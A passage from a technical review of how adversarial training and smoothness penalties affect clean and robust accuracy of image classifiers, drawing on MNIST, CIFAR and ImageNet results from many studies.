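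MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the smaller network's improvement is ten digits and could easily be chance. The larger network's improvement is about 36 digits, which is harder to explain by chance. Its average error of 0.782 per cent was the best result reported at the time for networks that do not use the layout of the pixels. However, Goodfellow and colleagues call it statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79 per cent achieved by fine-tuning a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that first learns to model the digits themselves, with dropout. Other methods could therefore reach the same accuracy without adversarial examples.

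The control experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues only partly identify the cause of the improvement. L1 weight decay, which also limits slopes, had not helped. Training on inputs moved along the scaled gradient, or rotated slightly, improved test accuracy much less than training on inputs moved in steps along the gradient's sign. For random noise, they report only the error on attacked digits, so the comparison does not show whether training with noise would also have improved accuracy on clean digits.

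Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained without dropout and only on digits perturbed by a sign step of 0.08. A network with two hidden layers of 800 ReLU units reached a test error of 0.78 per cent, compared with 1.40 per cent for ordinary training. With logistic units, the error was 1.00 instead of 1.60 per cent. The figures for ordinary training come from earlier papers by other groups, so differences in the training procedure may account for part of the gain. Nøkland also used the test set in the first experiments, which can make results look slightly better than they are.

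On CIFAR-10, the result depended on how Nøkland prepared the images. Adversarial training lowered the test error of a convolutional network from 14.50 to 13.62 per cent on whitened images, but raised it from 15.65 to 17.09 per cent on images that had only been shifted and rescaled as a whole. Whitening transforms the images so that they vary equally in all directions. A perturbation of a given size to a whitened image can therefore change the original pixels more in directions where images vary a lot than in directions where they hardly vary. The two networks had to become smooth in different directions, which may be why only one of them improved.

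### A smoothness penalty without labels

Adversarial training needs to know the correct label, because the attack looks for the input with the highest loss. In 2015 Takeru Miyato and colleagues proposed virtual adversarial training, which penalizes any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. The penalty at an input x is

max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)), with the maximum over all r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε,

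where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives at x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For probabilities p and q it is the sum of p_k log(p_k/q_k) over all classes k, and it is zero only when the two sets are the same. The label does not appear in the penalty, so it can also smooth the network around unlabelled images.

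The divergence is never negative and equals zero at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and the fast gradient methods can't use it to choose a direction. Miyato and colleagues instead estimate the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most. In the two-class linear example with w = (3, −4), the divergence is approximately p(1 − p)(w·r)²/2, where p is the probability of the correct class. At a margin of 2 and with ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.013. Doubling ε roughly quadruples the penalty, but only about doubles the rise in loss from an ordinary attack. Virtual adversarial training therefore acts more like the squared penalty of double backpropagation than like adversarial training with labels.

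Nøkland reports that the method reached a test error of 0.64 per cent on MNIST, lower than that of any method that used dropout. The network also used batch normalization, so the low error may not be due to the smoothness penalty alone.

### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

In 2019, Cihang Xie and colleagues reported that their method, AdvProp, improved test accuracy on photographs. They argued that clean and adversarial images produce different distributions of activity inside a network. Batch normalization estimates a single mean and variance for each unit, so the estimates fit neither kind of image well when a batch contains both.

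AdvProp trains a network with separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images and all other weights shared. At test time, the network uses only the layers for clean images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 percentage points to 85.2 per cent, and larger networks generally gained more than smaller ones.

This is evidence that adversarial images can be useful training data, but only weak evidence that smoothness improves test accuracy. Adversarial training directly smooths the function that uses the normalization statistics of adversarial images, but test accuracy is measured on a function with different normalization, which may be much steeper.

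### Losses on photographs

Most adversarial training on photographs follows the method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017, which uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, it made two residual networks much more robust but lowered their accuracy on unperturbed test images. Accuracy fell from 92.7 to 79.4 per cent for one network and from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent for a version with layers ten times as wide.

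Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this drop in clean accuracy for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Bunzel compared each model's clean accuracy with published results for ordinary training of the same architecture, or of a similar one if there was no exact match. The last column of the table uses only exact matches.

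| Images and norm ball | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean difference from ordinary training | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

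In comparisons between similar architectures, a robust model beat an ordinarily trained one in only two cases, both by about 0.4 points. The CIFAR-10 comparison used similar but not identical architectures. The ImageNet comparison used the same architecture, but Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe even though a better one was available later, so newer training techniques may explain the robust model's advantage.

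The published accuracies also come from different groups that used different procedures, so any single difference may be off by a point or more. An error of that size is too small to explain average losses of 8 to 17 points.

### The effect of the number of training images

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found both gains and losses in test accuracy within one experiment. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs grouped into broad classes such as dogs, insects and primates. For each dataset, they varied the amount of training data from a small sample to the whole set, and trained both normally and against attacks in L2 balls of several sizes.

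With few training images, adversarially trained networks had higher clean accuracy than normally trained ones, especially on MNIST. This advantage shrank as the training set grew, and beyond some size the normally trained networks were more accurate. On the full datasets, clean accuracy fell as the radius of the ball increased. Adding clean images to each training batch did not prevent the decline.

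Tsipras and colleagues explain the gain by treating adversarial training as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images with their original labels. A network cannot learn from a small sample alone which small changes are irrelevant, so training it to ignore changes within a norm ball provides this information. With enough data, the network can learn from the images which changes matter. If some small changes carry information about the class, penalizing the network for responding to them then lowers its accuracy. They suggest that the gain was weaker on photographs because insensitivity to changes within a norm ball matters less for those tasks.

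The experiment also shows that a result from a single dataset may not hold at other sample sizes. Smoothing appeared to improve accuracy on the small samples, but the full datasets supported the opposite conclusion.

### TRADES and the weight on smoothness

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called TRADES in 2019, which allows the user to choose how much weight smoothness gets. They split the robust error into the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack, and the share that it gets right but whose label changes somewhere in the norm ball. The objective has one term for each share:

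L(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The loss on the clean image keeps the prediction accurate. The divergence is the same as in virtual adversarial training and keeps the prediction constant across the ball, which is usually an L∞ ball. A constant classifier makes the divergence zero, so a large β favours constant predictions even if they fit the labels less well.

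Wu, Song and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. The robust accuracies in the table are for AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.2% | 71.2% |
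| 3 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 71.0% |
| 6 | 93.1% | 70.7% |

Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and did not make the network more robust. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3, but it varied by only 0.6 points over the whole range, so the exact peak is uncertain. Other researchers had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, which are convolutional networks with unusually wide layers. The best weight on smoothness therefore depends on the network, and increasing it further can lower both clean and robust accuracy. Preventing a label change raises robust accuracy only if the network's original label was correct.

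### Robust overfitting

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that the length of training matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, even after the network fits the training data almost perfectly. Robust accuracy on test images peaks during adversarial training, often soon after the learning rate first drops, and then falls for the rest of the run. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this robust overfitting is gradual and also occurs with strong multi-step attacks.

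Early stopping, which means using the version of the network that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, avoids most of the loss in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that it could match the gains from almost all earlier refinements of adversarial training. Several apparent advantages of new methods may therefore have been due to when the researchers stopped training.

In robust overfitting, a network keeps getting more stable around the training images while getting less stable around new ones, so smoothness at the training points does not guarantee smoothness elsewhere. During this period, clean test accuracy usually keeps rising slightly even as robust test accuracy falls.

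*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the generalization gap of the adversarial loss. The bound contains a term that grows with the number of training steps and does not shrink as the training set grows. Part of this term is proportional to the radius of the perturbation ball, so the bound allows a wider gap when the ball is larger or training is longer. The rest of the term stays positive at radius zero, so the bound doesn't show that the ball causes the overfitting.

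They also trained 229 networks on seven datasets to compare 13 training methods. Adversarial training, which smooths a network more strongly than training on random perturbations does, usually protected better against both attacks and random changes. But it gave lower clean accuracy, and the gap in robustness between training and test images was larger.

### Additional real and generated images

If adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, extra images should reduce the clean accuracy it loses. Yair Carmon and colleagues tested this in 2019 by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and using an ordinary classifier to label them. On RobustBench, their network has a clean accuracy of 89.7 per cent and a robust accuracy of 59.5 per cent. The original TRADES network, which was trained without extra images and has a slightly different architecture, scores 84.9 and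 53.1 per cent.

Later researchers generated the extra images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer with TRADES on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million generated ones. Robust accuracy in this table is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
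|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Clean accuracy rose by 17 points even though the objective and the norm ball were the same in every row, so much of the low clean accuracy in the first row was due to a lack of data, not an unavoidable conflict with robustness. Vision transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the gain for a convolutional network would probably be smaller. Surprisingly, a network trained only on generated images did about as well as the best mixture. The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, so it produced new variations on those images, not new photographs.

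### The best robust networks in 2025 and 2026

Bunzel's ranking of RobustBench models lists a WideResNet-94-16 modified with MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.6 per cent and its robust accuracy is 75.28 per cent. The best standard model has a clean accuracy of 99.5 per cent, 5.9 points higher. Some standard models in this comparison were also trained on huge collections of outside images, so the difference is not due to robustness alone.

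*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the WideResNet-94-16 of Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two rankings are more similar than they look, because MeanSparse starts from that network and suppresses small variations in its internal features after training, which raised robust accuracy from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues chose the size of their network and the amount of generated data by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, data and computing power. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90 per cent even with far more computing power. People also scored about 90 per cent on the attacked images, partly because some perturbations made the original class unrecognizable. Part of the remaining robust error may therefore come from assuming that the label never changes within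 the ball.

Wu, Song and colleagues reached a similar robust accuracy with a higher clean accuracy. When they tested a large vision transformer with AutoAttack, it classified 95.76 per cent of images correctly without the attack and 74.97 per cent under attack. Larger networks and longer training each improved both accuracies.

| Vision transformer | Training epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
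|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

They tested the final network from each run, without early stopping. Even so, robust accuracy was highest in the longest run, which suggests that 50 million generated images largely prevented robust overfitting.

The large transformer's accuracy on clean images is 95.76 per cent, about the same as the 96.0 per cent Bunzel gives for a WideResNet-28-10 after ordinary training. A fairer comparison would be with a large transformer trained normally on the same generated images, which might be more accurate still. The loss of clean accuracy remains much larger on CIFAR-100, where the most robust model has a clean accuracy of only 75.1 per cent, 21 points below the best standard model.

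### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without making a single network do both jobs. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine the class probabilities of a standard network g and a robust network h:

(1 − α)·p_g(x) + α·p_h(x).

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an attack on g can change the mixture by only a limited amount. If α is at least one half and h keeps its chosen class ahead of every other class by at least (1 − α)/α throughout the ball, the mixture's label cannot change there. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Logits are unbounded, so an attack could make g's logits large enough to outweigh h.

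The mixture works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose the robust network h has a weight of α = 0.8 and g has the remaining 0.2. If, on a clean image, h gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and a wrong class 0.45, while g gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the mixture gives them 0.52 and 0.36, which corrects h's mistake. If, on an attacked image, g gives a wrong class a probability of 1, while h gives the correct class 0.70 and that wrong class 0.20, the mixture still gives the correct class the higher probability, 0.56 against 0.36.

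Bai and colleagues also trained a small extra network that chooses α separately for each image, giving h more weight when the image looks like an attack. Because attacks can target this network too, the researchers tested the whole system with attacks designed to push α down. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.21 per cent clean accuracy and 38.72 per cent robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than that of any other model on RobustBench at the time.

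HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, an online list of results, gives the method a clean accuracy of 95.23 per cent and a robust accuracy of 68.06 per cent on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy is about seven points below the highest on RobustBench, so mixing shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy but does not remove the conflict between them.

The result is relevant to smoothness because the standard network needs no limit on its slopes. In the example with α = 0.8, the mixture keeps a fifth of the slope of g's probabilities, so it can be steep near an image. It is still robust because g's influence is bounded and h's margin is large enough to keep the label from changing. The steep component improves clean accuracy in this case.

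### An intermediate activation curvature

If smoother networks were always better, activation functions that bend more gently should help too. An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its total input, such as ReLU. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with families of smooth functions whose sharpest bend they could adjust. One of these is

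σ(z) = z/(1 + exp(−az)),

whose largest second derivative is a/2. For small a the function is almost straight near zero, and for large a it approaches ReLU.

They trained networks with three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. In all settings, robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10, and fell above and below that range. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

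| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Adjustable function above | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| ReLU | infinite, at its corner | 85.2% | 51.4% |

Swish bends more gently than ReLU but gave lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so a gentler bend does not always improve accuracy. ELU and GELU have similar largest second derivatives, but their robust accuracies differ by almost nine points, so the largest second derivative can't be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once.

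Their explanation is that too little curvature limits what the network can express, while too much makes the loss change sharply with the weights. However, changing a does not change which functions a network can represent, because doubling a has the same effect as doubling the weights and biases that feed into the units and halving the weights that lead out of them. The difference must therefore arise during training, for example from the size of the starting weights or from weight decay. Their sharpness measurements also do not show that the most robust networks have an intermediate curvature with respect to the input, because they concern changes in the weights and come from normally trained networks.

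### Why accuracy alone does not isolate smoothness

Besides changing a network's slopes, adversarial training adds information that the original training set does not contain, because it supplies new inputs at every step and gives them the labels of the originals. It also needs more capacity, because the network has to fit a whole ball around each training point instead of the point alone. Madry and colleagues found that small networks trained against strong attacks on MNIST could end up giving every digit the same label.

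The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter just as much. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on the same data and objective with two optimizers. Clean accuracy was 75.1 per cent with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 94.4 per cent with Lion. For a WideResNet, the choice made almost no difference. A loss of clean accuracy may therefore mean that the optimizer failed to find a smooth and accurate solution, even if one exists.

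Two earlier results suggest that smoothing itself causes part of the loss in clean accuracy. CURE lowered clean accuracy substantially without adversarial examples, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, for very small perturbations, training with a gradient penalty gave nearly the same accuracy as training on adversarial examples. The loss therefore doesn't require adversarial images, but slope penalties also use up capacity and make optimization harder, so these comparisons rule out only some of the other explanations.

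### Perturbation size, training data and model size

The radius of the ball explains some of the disagreement between experiments. On the full datasets of Tsipras and colleagues, larger balls reduced accuracy more. Among the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the average drop in accuracy is also smaller for an L2 radius of 0.5 than for an L∞ radius of 8/255, which allows L2 changes of up to 1.74. But the radius predicts the effect poorly across datasets. An L∞ radius of 0.25 accompanied a gain in accuracy on MNIST, while a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.25 leaves an MNIST digit readable, while much smaller changes can remove detail that helps to classify a photograph.

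The evidence on the amount of data is the best controlled, because Tsipras and colleagues varied it within each dataset. However, the 50 million generated images brought an adversarially trained transformer much closer to ordinary accuracy, so more data does not always make smoothing more harmful. Both results make sense if smoothing helps when ordinary training overfits badly, hurts once ordinary training has enough data, and hurts less once the harder adversarial task has enough data too. Overfitting also depends on the network, which may be why Goodfellow and colleagues saw a gain on all of MNIST, where their large network had overfitted without adversarial training.

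Larger networks usually lose less clean accuracy from adversarial training, or gain more. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, the narrower network lost 13.3 points and the wider one lost 7.9. On MNIST, the larger maxout network gained 0.36 points and the smaller one only 0.10. However, larger networks also overfit more in ordinary training, so part of the larger gain may come from a weaker baseline. In the photograph experiments, larger networks lost less accuracy, but only AdvProp, which uses separate statistics for clean images, produced a clear gain on a large dataset.

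## Comparisons across trained networks of smoothness and test error

Researchers also look for a link between smoothness and generalization by training many networks with different settings, measuring how sharply each one's output changes near the data, and checking whether the smoother networks make fewer mistakes on new inputs. This design can cover far more networks than an experiment with one smoothing method. But the setting that made a network smoother may also have improved it in some other way, so an association between smoothness and accuracy does not show that smoothness improves accuracy.

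### Slopes of normally trained networks

In 2018 Roman Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, varying the architecture, the optimizer and other settings. They measured smoothness by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities at test images. Networks with smaller norms tended to generalize better. Norms were larger in networks trained on random labels, which make generalization impossible, and smaller in networks trained with data augmentation, which usually improves it. The norm at a single test image also helped predict whether the network would classify that image correctly.

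Part of this association may come from confidence, because confident networks are often right and softmax flattens their probabilities. With two classes, if the logit difference has a slope of 5, the probability has a slope of 0.52 at a margin of 2 but only 0.03 at a margin of 5. A network that is confident on most test images therefore has a small norm even if its logits are as steep as another network's.

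Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of neural networks. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian among the training points they checked, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude.

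Near the data, the lower bound seems much closer than the upper bound to the true value. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images where a ResNet-18 was steepest and measured its slope at weighted averages of them. The slope rose by less than a factor of two. In a two-dimensional example, they could sample a million points across the whole input space. The steepest slope they found was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389.

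Both bounds grew during training. The lower bound rose to 63 times its initial value for a network with 256 units per hidden layer, and to 40 times for one with 65,536 units. A network therefore gets steeper as it learns to classify. The untrained network is the smoothest but classifies at about chance level, so comparing smoothness and accuracy across networks means little unless they fit their training data about equally well.

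### Width and double descent

As a network gets wider, its test loss often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough parameters to fit all its training data. A common explanation is that few parameter settings fit the data at the threshold, so the network's function may change sharply between training points, whereas a wider network can fit them smoothly.

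Khromov and Singh tested this by training convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The Lipschitz bounds and the average Jacobian norm rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell, much like the test loss. They found similar patterns on other datasets and with fully connected networks and vision transformers. Explicit regularization weakened the peak in both the loss and the Lipschitz bounds. The fall beyond the threshold is consistent with the law of robustness, whose lower limit on the Lipschitz constant shrinks as the number of parameters grows.

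However, larger logits alone can raise test loss without changing test error. If a network with two classes misclassifies an image by a margin of −2, the cross-entropy loss is 2.1. Multiplying all logits by ten raises the loss to 20 and makes the network ten times steeper, but it changes no predictions, so the error rate stays the same. The scale of the logits could therefore make slope and test loss rise together. Scale probably does not explain the whole pattern, because Khromov and Singh also saw the pattern with squared error, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their fixed targets.

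They also give a theoretical reason why slope and test loss might be related. Training the same network from different random starting points produces different functions, and the variance between them contributes to the expected test loss. Khromov and Singh prove that this variance is at most

3(C₁² + C₂²) · (average of ‖x‖²) + a constant,

where C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the average function and C₂ is the average Lipschitz constant of the separate networks. Small slopes therefore limit the variance, but the rest of the loss can still be large, as it is for a constant function.

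### The effect of label noise

Khromov and Singh expected a network's slope to rise with the amount of label noise until the network could no longer fit the noise, and then to fall. Fitting random labels should make a network steeper, because it has to give different outputs to similar images. But a network with too few parameters to fit them achieves its lowest loss by predicting roughly the same thing everywhere, which requires almost no slope.

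They tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of different widths, shuffling between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels. The slope did rise and then fall as the label noise increased. It also rose and then fell with width at every noise level, and more noise moved the peak towards wider networks, as it does the interpolation threshold in double descent.

Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than networks with fewer parameters, but no network can predict random labels on new images. Greater smoothness at larger widths is therefore not enough for generalization, which also requires labels that depend on the images.

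### Smoothness across training methods

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared networks that differed in their training objective instead of their width. For each test image x, they searched the L∞ ball of radius ε for the point x′ with the largest ratio

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f(x) is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The average of these ratios over the test images is their empirical Lipschitz constant. The search takes ten gradient steps and can miss the steepest point, so the true average may be higher.

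The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and the last column gives the gap in clean accuracy. Gradient regularization penalizes the input gradient, and TRADES penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities within the ball, with weight β.

| Training method | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Generalization gap |
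|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 6.2 points |
| Local linearity regularization | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 8.6 points |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 14.2 points |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 16.3 points |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 14.5 points |

The two steepest networks have the highest clean accuracy and the smallest gaps. Yang and colleagues conclude that making networks smooth, at least with these methods, seems to hurt generalization, unlike in linear classifiers. They blame the training methods, because they also prove that a smooth classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart.

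They group gradient regularization with normal training and local linearity regularization as methods that generalize much better than adversarial training and TRADES. Their CIFAR-10 results contradict this, because gradient regularization has a gap of 14.2 points, more than twice that of normal training and almost the same as that of TRADES. The grouping fits gradient regularization better on Restricted ImageNet, where its gap is 2.6 points, compared with 5.9 for adversarial training. But local linearity regularization has a larger gap there than TRADES, 5.3 points compared with 4.4, so the two groups overlap on that dataset as well.

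The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images also needs careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10, it is 3.9 points for gradient regularization and 49.9 for adversarial training. But the network with gradient regularization is robust on only about 25 per cent of its training images, so its gap could not exceed about 25 points, while the adversarially trained network is robust on about 93 per cent. The normally trained network has no gap because it fails under attack on both training and test images.

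On MNIST, the smoothest network was also the most accurate, provided the network was large enough. TRADES with β = 6 reduced the larger network's Lipschitz constant from 23.1 to 1.4, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 99.51 to 99.59 per cent. For the smaller network, the same method reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 0.8 points to about zero but lowered clean accuracy from 99.2 to 97.5 per cent. The smaller network therefore made about three times as many mistakes on new digits, even though its gap had shrunk.

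### Slopes without margins

Gradient regularization and adversarial training produced almost equally smooth networks on CIFAR-10, but gradient regularization gave only half the robust accuracy. This is probably mainly because the empirical Lipschitz constant leaves out the margin. At the edge of the ball, a ratio of 28.5 means that the network's outputs change by a total of 28.5 × 0.031 ≈ 0.88. If the outputs are logits, this change can flip a label only if the margin is smaller than 0.88. The attack flipped about 74 per cent of the images that the network with gradient regularization had classified correctly, but only 48 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Since the two networks had nearly equal slopes, this suggests that gradient regularization left many more images with small margins.

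The Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to robustness across methods in other pairs of networks too. The network with local linearity regularization has a constant more than three times that of the one with gradient regularization, but about the same robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 gave a higher constant than gradient regularization (2,145 against 887) but also a higher robust accuracy (79.9 against 62.1 per cent).

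Dividing each slope by the margin could therefore change the ranking by smoothness. The normally trained network would almost certainly remain the least smooth on CIFAR-10, because its robust accuracy is zero. The order of the other networks is much less certain.

### Dropout

Yang and colleagues also trained some of the networks again with dropout, which gives a more controlled comparison because the objective stays the same within each pair. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, listing the value without dropout first. Robust self-training here minimizes a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses on labelled images.

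| Training method | Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 425.7 → 384.5 | 93.8% → 93.9% | 0% → 0% | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 → 31.6 | 83.5% → 85.2% | 43.5% → 43.1% | 16.3 → 14.5 |
| Robust self-training | 23.8 → 34.5 | 83.9% → 85.5% | 41.8% → 40.2% | 15.9 → 14.0 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 → 14.7 | 85.6% → 86.4% | 46.6% → 49.0% | 14.2 → 12.6 |
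| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 84.5% → 84.7% | 48.6% → 52.3% | 14.5 → 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy and narrowed the gap in every pair, but it also raised the Lipschitz constants of the networks trained with adversarial training and robust self-training. One passage in the paper wrongly claims that dropout lowers the constant for all methods. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout again raised clean accuracy in every pair. It lowered the Lipschitz constant of every network except the normally trained one, whose constant rose slightly, from 149.8 to 152.4.

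Within a training method, robust accuracy followed the Lipschitz constant much more closely than clean accuracy did. In all nine pairs across the two datasets where robust accuracy was above zero, it rose when dropout lowered the Lipschitz constant and fell when dropout raised it. Clean accuracy improved whether the network became smoother or steeper. Some of the differences, such as the drop of 0.4 points for adversarial training, are small enough to be chance.

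### Wider networks under adversarial training

In normal training, networks past the interpolation threshold have smaller slopes the wider they are. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in adversarial training. They measured perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted label, correct or not, stays the same throughout the ball. The table shows their results for TRADES on CIFAR-10, where the width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer of a WideResNet-34.

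| Width factor | β | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At the same β, wider networks classified more clean images correctly but were less stable. Wu and colleagues suggest that researchers had missed the drop in stability because robust accuracy combines the two measures, and the gain in clean accuracy usually outweighed it. Raising β to 18 made the widest network more accurate and more stable than the narrowest network at β = 6, so a wide network can be smooth if the objective puts enough weight on smoothness.

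They attribute the lower stability to larger loss gradients. For fully connected ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove that the L2 norm of the loss gradient anywhere in a small ball is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. This bound grows with width, but that does not prove that the gradient does. Their measurements are more direct evidence, since the largest loss gradient found during ten attack steps was generally larger for wider networks.

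These results may be compatible with those of Khromov and Singh, who measured the slope of the outputs after normal training. Adversarial training needs more capacity, so its interpolation threshold probably lies at a much greater width. Wu and colleagues' networks may still have been on the rising side of the peak, but neither group tested this.

### From flat weights to smooth inputs

Recent work connects the smoothness of a network to its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The two are related through sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Suppose the loss along one weight θ is sθ²/2, where s is the sharpness. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηs, so the steps keep growing if s exceeds 2/η. That limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 for 0.1. Training with a large learning rate therefore cannot settle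 where the loss is very sharp.

Low sharpness can limit input curvature because a change in the input has the same effect as a certain change in the first layer's weights. If that layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, moving x by δ changes the result by Wδ. Adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W while leaving x alone changes it by the same amount. The size of this weight change is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, which gives, for the loss on one example,

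input curvature ≤ (‖W‖²/‖x‖²) × sharpness in the first layer's weights.

With ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖x‖ = 10, the input curvature is at most 0.04 times the sharpness.

Low sharpness alone does not guarantee low input curvature. In a ReLU network, doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the function and its input curvature unchanged, but divides the sharpness in the first layer's weights by four. The factor ‖W‖² in the bound compensates for this. Sharpness also usually refers to the average training loss, which can be flat even if the loss on some examples is sharp.

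In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove that, up to approximations, a larger learning rate lowers expected input curvature. Their proof assumes that training is close to a stable solution and that a sum over layers, whose first term is essentially ‖x‖²/‖W‖², does not shrink as the learning rate rises.

They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by measuring how far a small perturbation could change the direction of the input gradient. Training a ResNet-50 near the largest stable learning rate reduced this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to about 2, and raised accuracy from 77 to 83 per cent. A penalty on the squared loss gradient, as in double backpropagation, gave a sensitivity of 0.11 and an accuracy of 84 per cent.

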